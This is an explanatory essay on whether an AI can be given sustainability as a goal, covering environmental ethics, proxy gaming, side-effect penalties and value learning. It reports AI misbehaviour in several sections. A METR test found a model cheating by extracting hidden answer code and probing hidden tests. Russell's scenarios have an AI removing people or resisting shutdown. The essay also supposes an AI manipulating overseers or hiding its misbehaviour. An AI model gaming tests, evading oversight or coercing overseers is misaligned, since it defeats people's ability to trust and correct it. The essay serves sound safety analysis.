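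A developer would have a problem on either view. If Elstein and Hurka are right, the developer can write down the part about keeping something going, but can't determine what is "worth keeping" from forestry data, however much there is. If McDowell is right, the developer may not be able to write down even the first part. Sustainability in the planners' sense is then a value-laden category, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks "poison" is. An AI could do without values only if the evaluation were added to a complete description, such as a stock of at least 500 tonnes of fish, and someone would already have used their values to choose that figure.

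### Values inside scientific claims

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that a claim can be scientific even if it depends on values. She calls an empirical claim about causes or correlations a *mixed claim* if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. Her subject is well-being, but "felling single trees is more sustainable than clear-cutting" is a mixed claim too. Foresters can test it on matched plots of land, and the result may not be the one they hoped for.

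They could make the claim value-free by rewording it as "felling single trees scores higher on measure M". But a landowner choosing between the two methods would then ask whether M measures anything that matters, and answering that requires a value judgement. Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep mixed claims but handle them carefully, because researchers may build in a value without noticing it or treat a disputed value as settled. She wants researchers to state their value judgements, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those affected.

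"Humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries" is also a mixed claim, at least in spirit, because defining a boundary involves a judgement about acceptable risk. It meets Alexandrova's standards fairly well, since Rockström and colleagues stated in 2009 where the definition relies on that judgement. The Potsdam Institute's website meets them less well when it calls the boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails", a phrase that leaves the judgement out.

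Zina Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, discusses the proposal that scientists could always avoid the judgement by flipping a coin. She points out that a choice can involve values because they justify it, motivate it or influence it indirectly, or because the choice helps or harms things that people value.

Her distinctions would apply if scientists drew the CO2 limit at random from between 350 and 450 parts per million. Today's air would then have roughly a one in four chance of counting as safe. Nobody's values would have motivated the number. But if governments relied on it, it would still affect how much flooding and drought people faced, and nobody could justify the number to those people.

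A standard can depend on humans without being arbitrary. A limit drawn at random would be arbitrary, because there would be no reason to prefer it to a slightly higher or lower one. But people can defend a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by pointing to what they stand to lose. Similarly, the right height for a doorway depends on how tall people are, and a builder who ignored that would be making a mistake.

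### Values that people hold and values that serve people

A measure can rest on good human reasons and still seem too narrow if those reasons are all about humans. Bernard Williams addresses this worry in his 1992 essay *Must a Concern for the Environment Be Centred on Human Beings?* He grants that questions about conservation are human questions, and that the answers must rest on values people can understand and live by. But those values don't have to be about human interests. People can care about whales or a mountain that nobody climbs, and this care is as much a human value as the wish for cheap timber.

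"Human values" can mean the values that people hold or the values that serve people. The objection to sustainability as a goal for AI depends only on the first meaning.

Bryan Norton thinks a human-centred view can protect much of nature if it doesn't simply accept people's existing wants. In *Environmental Ethics and Weak Anthropocentrism* (1984), he distinguishes two kinds of preference. A *felt preference* is any desire that a particular experience could satisfy at least temporarily, such as wanting a hardwood table. A *considered preference* is one that a person would express after careful thought, having checked that it fits a world view with sound science and defensible moral and aesthetic ideals. *Strong anthropocentrism* explains all value by felt preferences. *Weak anthropocentrism*, which Norton defends, also counts considered preferences and the ideals behind them.

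A weak anthropocentrist can therefore tell the owner of the table that he shouldn't have wanted it. Norton adds that contact with nature helps people form better preferences. On this view, when the old forest is cut down, people lose its timber and its views, and also something that might have changed their minds. Norton can argue this without claiming that the forest has intrinsic value. For an AI, though, considered preferences are much harder to find than felt ones. Purchase records are evidence of what people wanted, but nobody has a record of what they would want after long, careful thought.

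Richard Routley described a case that is hard for any human-centred view in *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973). The last man alive after a general collapse sets about destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if possible. Most people feel he does wrong, although he harms no other human being. In another version, the last generation of people know they can't have children. They turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations and farm all the usable land until they die.

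A last generation that destroys its forests is a good test for measures of sustainability. The Brundtland definition doesn't count against what they do, because there will be no future generations whose needs they could compromise. Pezzey's definition requires that well-being not decline for millennia, but nobody will be left whose well-being could decline. On the temporal definition, an ecologist could report that the forests didn't last without implying that anything had gone wrong. A weak anthropocentrist can at least object that wanton destruction conflicts with ideals a thoughtful person would hold. Routley's supporters would find this objection roundabout, because they think the wrong lies in what happens to the forest, whatever ideals the people cutting it down hold.

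It is hard to know how far to trust our reaction to such cases. We have all lived in a world where destroying a forest hurts somebody, and our feelings may not adjust when a philosopher stipulates that it won't. The animals also complicate the case, since killing them cuts short lives that might have gone well for them. If the last man has only trees and ferns left to destroy, it is less obvious that he does wrong.

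Anyone who does condemn him is also judging a world without people from within a world that has them. The case is therefore good evidence for Williams's claim that humans can hold values that don't serve humans, but it doesn't show that the ferns would have value if there had never been anyone to value them.

### If there are truths about what should last

*Moral realists* believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the whole human measure of sustainability could be wrong even if everyone agrees on it, just as everyone might once have been wrong about the age of the Earth. A very capable AI might then discover the mistake, because it could be better informed and more consistent than any person and would have no financial stake in how resources are used.

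Realism does not imply that owls matter. It might turn out that only people matter, or that something matters which nobody has thought of. An AI that knew the truth might also not act on it. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge something to be good without being at least slightly motivated by it. Others think that an agent could know that the old wood ought to stay and not care.

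The result would also be hard to check. Suppose an AI concluded that no amount of timber justifies the loss of a single beetle species. People could check its facts and logic to try to find out whether it had discovered something or its training had gone wrong. But eventually they would have to ask whether the conclusion seemed right to them, which would mean relying on the same judgement the AI was supposed to have corrected.

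Natural selection shaped what humans care about by rewarding survival and reproduction. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that if some truths about value don't depend on what people value, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them, unless selection favoured people who saw those truths, which she considers poor science. Realists have replied that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we can use to correct our first impressions, as we do in physics. But an AI that learns from human writing starts from values with the same evolved origin, so if it agrees with people about the value of forests, that is only weak evidence that either is right.

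A natural-law argument posted on an AI discussion forum in 2026 is a more down-to-earth kind of realism. According to this argument, alignment researchers go wrong by starting from preferences, which are unstable and often bad for the people who have them. Even asking what people would want if they were wiser requires a standard of wisdom that doesn't come from preferences. On this view, the standard comes from the nature of things. A heart that doesn't circulate blood is defective, whatever anyone thinks of it. In the same way, people can discover through medicine, psychology and history what a human being needs to flourish, and that should guide an AI.

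This is partly right. People can be wrong about what is good for them, and research on nutrition or loneliness can show it. Such research could help measure sustainability by making the "essential needs" in the Brundtland definition much less vague.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what it is for a thing to flourish to what anyone ought to bring about. There are facts about flourishing for every species. A bark beetle that can't bore into a spruce is a defective bark beetle, but this gives a forester no reason to help it. Deriving a goal for an AI from facts about human flourishing requires the further premise that the AI should promote human flourishing, and biology doesn't contain that premise. The forum argument defers the extension from hearts to morality. Even if we grant the premise, the argument so far doesn't settle how much of today's flourishing people should give up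 for people born in two hundred years.

### If there are no values without valuers

*Constructivists* deny that any truths about value hold independently of everyone who values anything. They think a value judgement is true if it follows from the standpoint of those who make such judgements, once their facts are correct and their reasoning is sound. On this view, every measure of sustainability depends on valuers, so it makes no sense to criticise the human measure for doing so.

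People can still be wrong by their own standards. Managers whose fixed quota wipes out the fish have made this kind of mistake, and so has someone who cares about suffering in dogs but, for no reason he can give, ignores it in pigs. Constructivists can therefore agree with realists that people's present measure of sustainability is probably wrong in places, though they disagree about what makes it wrong.

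They also disagree among themselves about how much all valuers have in common. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity, meaning the capacity to choose one's own ends. If an AI acted for reasons in her sense, it too would be committed to this, and it would be mistaken to treat people as mere material. Many philosophers doubt that so much follows from the bare idea of acting for reasons.

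Street is another kind of constructivist, closer to Hume. She thinks a valuer's reasons for action depend on the values it happens to start with. On her view, a perfectly consistent being that cared only about the number of trees would make no mistake in replacing an old wood with a dense plantation, however much people hated the result. If Street is right, an AI with that goal would not come to care about what people value just by becoming more intelligent or forming true beliefs about forests. The people who build it would have to give it some concern for what they value, or for what they would value on reflection.

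## What happens when an AI pursues a fixed measure of sustainability?

The most direct way to give an AI some concern for what people value is to choose a measure of sustainability, write it as a formula and reward the system for scoring well. But even a formula that describes the world accurately can fail once someone has a reason to raise the score. Governments have already seen this happen with a greenhouse gas, with no AI involved.

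### Paying factories to destroy a gas

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), industrialised countries could pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them as their own. Some of the projects burned HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of CO2, based on the estimate of its global warming potential at the time. According to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, buyers of credits would therefore pay around $140,000 for each tonne destroyed, about 70 times what it cost to burn. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* reports that there were only 19 such projects and that they accounted for half of all the scheme's credits.

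The conversion accurately describes the climate effect. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 that a plant would otherwise have released has about the same benefit over a century as keeping 11,700 tonnes of CO2 out of the air. But a plant can also burn more gas by making more. Suppose it produces 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 3% as much HFC-23. Burning those 300 tonnes earns it $42 million in credits. If its engineers halved the waste, it would earn only $21 million, so it has a financial reason to keep the waste high. Burning a tonne of gas that a plant made in order to burn does nothing for the climate, yet whoever buys the credits is allowed to emit another 11,700 tonnes of CO2.

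Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it than when they could, and that the amount of refrigerant they made seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. Those rules limited how much refrigerant production could count towards credits. The campaign group EIA (2010) reports that several plants produced exactly the eligible amount each year, after making lower or more variable amounts before the credits began. Officials had meant the limit as a safeguard, but it had become a production target. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the scheme.

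The refrigerant also damages the ozone layer and, tonne for tonne, warms the planet 1,810 times as much as CO2. The Kyoto Protocol doesn't cover it, so the credits didn't reflect either harm. The projects destroyed a lot of gas that would otherwise have escaped, and the rules denied plants credit for some of it, so the net effect on emissions may have been close to zero, which is still a poor result for such a large share of the scheme's credits.

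Schneider proposed a strict benchmark for how much waste gas could earn credits. In 2011 the CDM's board cut the creditable amount from as much as 3% of refrigerant output to 1%. The plant in the example would then earn credits for 100 tonnes whether it made 150 tonnes of waste or 300. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that plants in Russia, under a sister scheme, increased their waste gas production to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra gas.

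In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) doubts that a better formula is enough and models the scheme as a game. The board would prefer that a company never build a useless plant. Once the plant is running, though, the gas will escape unless the board pays to have it burned, so paying is better for the climate. The company foresees this and builds the plant. The board loses even if it understands the situation fully, because nobody believes its threat to withhold credits. The model assumes that funders can't commit to refusing. The European ban suggests that they sometimes can, although it came after years of payments. A capable AI could exploit its overseers in the same way, by anticipating what they will do once it has left them with only bad options.

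### What happens to everything the measure leaves out

The makers of refrigerant exploited a gap in one formula. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such a gap must lead to harm, whatever the formula. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, such as timber, carbon storage, wildlife and public access. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person can't list everything that matters, so they give a robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, fewer than *L*. The robot then raises the proxy's value step by step as far as the limits allow.

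Their worked example is a system that recommends online content, but the same arithmetic applies to a forest. The person's utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more resources than the last. The proxy is timber plus carbon. Suppose the forest starts with some resources unused.

| Stage | Timber | Carbon | Wildlife | Access | Proxy | Utility |
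|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Wildlife and access in decline | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. An early inspector would have found the robot doing a good job, and no one could have detected the later decline from the proxy alone.

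Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If some wildlife were left, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to produce a little more timber. That would raise the proxy, so this could not be the final state. The damage depends on how low the missing attributes can go. In the table, it is limited because they cannot fall below zero.

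Their main theorem covers cases without such a comfortable floor. Let *s* be a state of the world, *U*(*s*) the person's utility and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 the limit on resources. The theorem requires that, for every level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact, which here roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less to people or takes more resources than the last. If even one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy takes the person below any given level of utility, however low. This happens whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, there is a proxy that the robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning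 to at least *u*.

The proof assumes that every attribute uses up resources that the robot could use for something else, which isn't always true of forests. Old trees store carbon and also shelter owls, so a robot that maximised carbon might protect some owls without lowering its score. The theorem also assumes that the robot maximises the proxy. A system that stopped at the second row of the table would have done good without causing harm.

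Timber and carbon were the right things to ask for at the start, because they were in the shortest supply and extra resources did the most good there, but it was a mistake to keep asking for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore analyse one remedy in which the person changes the proxy at regular intervals, always choosing the attributes where resources currently do the most good. They prove that utility then rises as long as some attributes are still clearly more worth improving than others, the robot wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person can step in. If the robot may be wasteful, it could destroy any amount of wildlife for a tiny amount of timber, and the only safe order is to switch it off at once.

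Another remedy is to hold every missing attribute constant. In the table, wildlife and access would stay at 5, and the robot would have to stop in the second row. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But the robot can hold wildlife constant only if it knows to include it, and the person left attributes out because nobody could list them all. They acknowledge that this is difficult.

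A measure can also go wrong by including too much. Suppose an AI earns 100 points for planting a new wood and then nothing for 99 years while the trees grow, an average of one point a year. Because planting requires seedlings, its developers add two points for each year it keeps a nursery well stocked. If it can't do both at once, the highest-scoring plan is to tend the nursery for ever and plant nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a model with this structure, in which even a small reward for a means can keep a system from ever pursuing the end. Many indicators of sustainability, such as the number of inspections or the area under a management plan, measure means of this kind.

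### Models that exploit their tests

All of this assumes a system that looks for any way to raise its score, including ways its designers never thought of. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Woodson (2020) that the only reason chess programs don't bribe the referee is that they aren't smart enough to think of it. He concluded that a machine with the wrong objective does more harm the smarter it is.

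Recent models sometimes cheat to score well on a test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would decide its score.

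METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a task length of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The cheating had made the test a less reliable measure of what the model could do.

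The evidence has limits. METR thinks that the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats, and OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. However, Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating in its own documentation. The tests involved software, not fisheries, but a measure of sustainability also reaches an AI as numbers in a computer. For a system that manages a fish stock, altering the survey data might be easier than restoring the stock.

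METR is somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

### An AI that saves the planet by removing people

In Russell's (2019) version of the best-known story about a fixed environmental goal, a superintelligent climate control system is told to return CO2 to preindustrial levels and decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. The story depends on a measure that omits people and an AI that optimises without limit and has enough power to carry out its plan.

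A CO2 target omits people. The Brundtland definition and Pezzey's both mention them, but neither rules anything out once nobody is left, as with Routley's last generation. A measure that protects people has to count their disappearance as a loss.

Unlimited optimisation matters because there are many ways to lower CO2, and a system that settled for the first adequate plan would probably find one that leaves people alone. Even an AI that optimised without limit might not start by getting rid of people. If everyone vanished tomorrow, emissions from fuel would stop, but the AI would still have to remove the excess CO2 already in the air, and it would need our factories until it had its own. Once it could manage without people, they would become a problem for it because they use land and energy, keep emitting CO2 and might switch it off.

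The AI also needs the means to act and to overcome resistance. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would foresee and prevent attempts to stop it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) goes further and claims that a highly competent machine, combined with people who can't specify their preferences perfectly, is enough to assure catastrophe. That seems too strong unless "competent" already includes having power. A system that can only write proposals needs officials to approve them and people to carry them out, and few officials would approve this one.

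Forbidding the AI to kill, the obvious repair, might not be enough. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, reports Russell's reply that the AI might persuade people to have fewer children, so that the population reaches zero more slowly. Someone could then require a population of at least eight billion, but the AI might keep those people alive in conditions that none of them would choose. *Book Review* (2020), an essay on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, says that a large part of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* consists of examples of such repairs failing. Each constraint does prevent a real disaster, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it protects one more attribute, but under the theorem's conditions a single unprotected attribute can be enough to cause ruin.

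In another of Russell's examples, the constraints are there from the start. Governments ask an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans and, knowing the danger of badly worded wishes, insist that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The AI invents a catalyst that works very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people suffocate. A quarter is actually too small a loss to suffocate people. The air in Bogotá, 2,600 metres above sea level, has about a quarter less oxygen per breath than air on the coast, and millions of people live there. A larger loss would kill people, though, and the governments' constraints did not mention oxygen.

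The ocean example needs weaker assumptions than the story about CO2. The AI doesn't have to optimise without limit, because the catalyst would also suit a system that only had to bring acidity back to a set level and then stop. The AI also doesn't have to fight anyone. The process only has to be fast and irreversible, and nobody has to notice the problem with oxygen before approving it. A careful review of the plan could prevent the disaster, provided the reviewers understood the chemistry or the AI told them about the side effect.

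### Penalising every side effect

Nobody can write down everything that an AI must not damage. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalising all large side effects, not just bad ones, because to tell which are bad the AI would have to learn what people care about.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed one such penalty, *relative reachability*, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). For every state the world could be in, the AI compares how easily it could now bring that state about with how easily it could have done so from a *baseline*, such as the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across these states. If the AI cuts down a 300-year-old oak, it can no longer reach any state that contains that oak, so the penalty is high. If it moves a pile of logs, it can move them back, so the penalty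 is close to zero.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Here the AI has a set of extra goals besides its main one. It doesn't pursue them, but its score falls if an action changes how well it could pursue them. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where *Qᵢ* is how well the AI could do on extra goal *i* after the action, and *a*₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. A number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the main reward.

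Suppose draining a marsh would earn an AI 10 points on its main goal, but would also lower its attainable score for keeping ducks from 10 to 2 and raise its attainable score for growing wheat from 4 to 9. The penalty counts the gain in wheat as well as the loss in ducks, so it is 8 + 5 = 13, which is then multiplied by a weight, λ. If λ is 0.5, the AI would lose 6.5 points by draining the marsh, so it drains it. If λ is 1, it would lose 13 points, so it leaves the marsh alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalising changes in both directions helps to avoid giving the AI a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

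Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the AI behaved cautiously and still did its job even when the extra goals were random, and so carried no information about what the designers wanted. An AI that keeps many options open apparently tends to keep open the ones its designers want. This is the best evidence that a machine can avoid some damage without knowing what people value. The experiments used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and it isn't clear how many random goals it would take to protect a beetle in a real forest.

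Somebody also has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting it as the system runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Developers then don't have to guess its value, but they still have to decide which outcomes are undesirable and how often they can be allowed to occur.

### Who chooses the baseline?

A side effect is measured against a baseline, and in a warming climate the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose a reef has 100 species of coral today and will have 20 in fifty years if the AI does nothing. If the baseline is today's reef, the AI is penalized for every species that disappears, whatever the cause. This gives it a reason to interfere with other people's fishing, shipping and power stations, and even with natural changes on the reef.

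The baseline could instead be the world in which the AI never acted, where 20 species remain after fifty years. If the AI had wiped out the other 80 itself, its measured impact on the number of species would by then be zero. If the penalty covers every departure from the baseline, an AI already rewarded for saving the 80 could improve its score by letting them die. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

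They avoid it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that earlier good deeds become part of the baseline. But doing nothing can be harmful. For a car on a winding road, it means driving off the road, so a crash carries no penalty because it would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but admit that it is hard to define such a baseline for every task. Suppose an AI runs a coal-fired electricity grid. Its developers have to decide whether "doing nothing" means cutting off the power or continuing to burn coal. If it means burning coal, the AI would not be penalized for the emissions.

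The developers choose what to treat as normal, much as the scientists behind the planetary boundaries did when they chose the Holocene. People on a low-lying island and people who own coal mines would probably make different choices, and the mathematics of side effects gives no reason to prefer either one. A penalty on all large changes also works against the purpose of a sustainability AI. Removing hundreds of billions of tonnes of CO2 from the air would be one of the largest deliberate changes people had ever made, and the AI would count it as a side effect unless someone made an exception.

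Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight in the penalty, because we often value some states much more than others. The weights would let an AI treat the loss of the last old oak as worse than the loss of a particular arrangement of gravel. But somebody has to know what people care about to set the weights, and penalising every side effect was attractive because the AI did not need that knowledge.

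## Can an AI learn from people what they mean by sustainability?

With value learning, developers would not have to write down everything that matters. They would show an AI which forests people call sustainable and which they don't, or let it watch foresters at work, and the AI would have to infer what matters. How well it could do this depends partly on how hard the category is to learn from examples.

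### Poison and other unnatural categories

Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the difficulty in 2008 with the example of poison. Hemlock and cyanide are poisons, and carrots and water aren't, but to see why, you have to find out what each one does to a human body, not just look at the substance. This is still a question of fact, so a chemist who didn't care about people could run the tests.

Yudkowsky then compares a poison that destroys a kidney with one that destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough of it to keep the body breathing in a hospital. Both leave a breathing body, but most people would call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal because they care far more about the brain than about a kidney. If a poison damages the brain very badly without quite destroying it, people disagree about whether the patient is still alive in the sense that matters, and no experiment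 can settle this until they agree on which facts count. Yudkowsky calls a value-laden category like this an *unnatural* category.

A boundary like this can look simple to people but need a very long description in purely factual terms. Suppose people use an AI with complete knowledge of human biochemistry to search for a cancer drug with no important side effects. One candidate raises a thyroid hormone by 5%, which hardly anyone would mind. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's emotions, which many people would mind a lot. The word "important" is enough for us because we already have the values it depends on. An AI without those values would need a long list of which changes matter and how much, and it couldn't get that list by learning more biochemistry.

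The gaps show up in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose developers train a classifier on 10,000 forests that ecologists have labelled sustainable or unsustainable, and it agrees with the ecologists on 99% of new forests. In all the sustainable forests, beetles bore into dead wood and help it rot, which returns nutrients to the soil. Later, an AI starts managing a forest where the beetles are dying out and replaces them with tiny machines that do the same job. The trees grow as before and the soil stays rich. The rules "dead wood keeps rotting" and "beetles keep living" gave the same answer for every forest in the training data, so the classifier may have learned either one. If it learned the rule about dead wood, it will rate the forest with machines as highly as one with beetles.

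Many ecologists would be appalled, though some might accept the machines as a stopgap. Their labels don't cover the question, because it had never occurred to them. Labeling another 10,000 ordinary forests wouldn't help, since beetles do the boring in those too. And if machines cost less to maintain than beetles, an AI that seeks a high score at low cost has a reason to choose the case the labels don't cover.

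Having the AI ask people whenever a forest looks unfamiliar would prevent many mistakes, but Yudkowsky hints that an instruction to ask people also contains unnatural categories. If an AI rewords its question until the ecologists say yes, it has asked them in some sense. People would say that it hadn't really asked, so the AI would also have to learn what they count as really asking.

### Learning from actions and from comparisons

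*Inverse reinforcement learning*, one method of value learning, infers what people value from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and the system looks for behaviour that scores well. The inverse method observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a forester fells no tree younger than 80 years, the system may infer that she values an 80-year-old trunk much more than a 60-year-old one.

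Copying the forester would be easier, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions cases where a reward function is more useful. An AI that has to outperform the forester, or work in a country with different trees, needs to know what she is trying to achieve. Early versions of the method picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later versions usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value to the person, so people make small mistakes often and big ones rarely.

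A *reward model*, which developers train on human comparisons to score an AI's outputs, can use the same assumption. People see two options, such as two plans for a forest, and say which is better. The model learns to give each option a score, *r*, that predicts their choices. If the probability of choosing A is proportional to exp(r(A)), and the probability of choosing B to exp(r(B)), then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

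Two options with the same score each win half the time. An option that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins about 95%.

Suppose A is a timber forest, B is a wild forest, and A wins 60 of 100 comparisons. The formula requires exp(r(A) − r(B)) to be 60/40, or 1.5, so the timber forest gets a lead of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. The lead is the same whether 60 people firmly want timber and 40 firmly want the wild forest, or a single person wavers and picks timber 60 times out of 100. These situations call for different responses. Two groups in conflict might settle for some forest of each kind, while a person who wavers might want to know more before choosing. Developers can't tell the cases apart from the score alone, but they can if they record who gave each answer and ask the same people again.

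The score also doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each person. The people who want the wild forest may mind losing it far more than the others would mind getting less timber. An AI that picks the higher score would choose timber for every forest it manages.

Treating mistakes as random noise causes another problem, because many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose 70% of people who see two photographs choose a dense green plantation over a patchy old wood because they think the plantation is healthier. They would choose the old wood if they knew what lived there. The reward model scores the plantation 0.85 higher, and showing the photographs to more people makes that estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

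### A forester who wants the opposite

To correct for people's mistakes, a system has to identify which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what she wants, and the *planner* *p*, which includes all her biases, turns those wants into actions. The system is given her exact *policy* π, meaning everything she would do in every situation, and looks for a pair that produces it, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

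Far too many pairs do. Each of the following descriptions fits the same forester.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Timber, and some owls | Sensibly, apart from the usual human biases |
| As little timber and as few owls as possible | As if she wanted the opposite, with the same biases |
| Nothing | In the same way whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | Perfectly |

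The descriptions all match everything she would ever do, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An AI that settled on the reversed description would try to destroy timber and owls on her behalf. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an AI does for her, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the evidence.

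When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the forester's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The forester who wants nothing and the one who acts for the sake of acting come close to that minimum, because describing either adds only a few lines to the program for the behaviour. The reversed forester is about as simple as the sensible one, differing from her only by two minus signs.

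The sensible description is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the forester would need many details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible description is much longer, and they call this a conjecture.

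They conclude that value learning needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how rational they are, and that observation can't supply these. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree that somebody is behaving irrationally. But their judgments differ between cultures, and the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

The proofs also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in symbol for the sensible forester, she would be the simplest explanation. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing may come fairly close to having such a symbol, because people constantly explain each other's behaviour by ordinary wants and ordinary mistakes, and almost never by reversed ones. But relying on those explanations means assuming that people mostly mean what they say about their wants, which is also a normative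 assumption, though a very reasonable one.

For sustainability, the difficult cases are more ordinary than a reversed forester. Suppose a country overfishes its cod for thirty years. Perhaps its people don't care about later generations, or they care but are short-sighted, or every crew wants the fish to last but doesn't trust the others to stop. The catch records are consistent with all three explanations. An AI that wrongly concluded the people were indifferent would continue the overfishing for them more efficiently.

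### Could evolution supply the missing assumption?

One proposal is to define human values using evolutionary psychology, which studies behaviour as a product of natural selection. Human values would then be the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved as a social species, including a sense of fairness and a liking for parks, flowers and seashores. An AI learning these values could investigate them scientifically. It would also have a theory of when following them has bad results. For instance, our ancestors benefited from seeking out sugar and fat, but the same craving can now lead to diabetes.

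Supporters think evolved intuitions rank some outcomes clearly, with human extinction close to the bottom, but leave others open. They also conclude that people should be very slow to accept any choice they might later regret and couldn't undo. They admit that much of the field is still plausible guesses that are hard to test.

Evolution doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, though, because natural selection acts on what an animal does. The reversed forester does exactly what the sensible one does, so she would survive and raise children just as well, and selection would not have favoured either. Brain scans might give evidence beyond behaviour, but researchers would still have to assume, for example, that activity in a pain circuit means the person wants the pain to stop.

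The proposal also does not easily explain why people disagree about what should last. Foresters in the United States moved from counting timber to counting species within a few decades, much too fast for human nature to have changed. The hunters who probably helped drive mammoths to extinction had much the same evolved psychology as the people who run nature reserves today. Evolution may explain why people care about their children and like views with trees, but people with the same evolved preferences have supported very different measures of sustainability.

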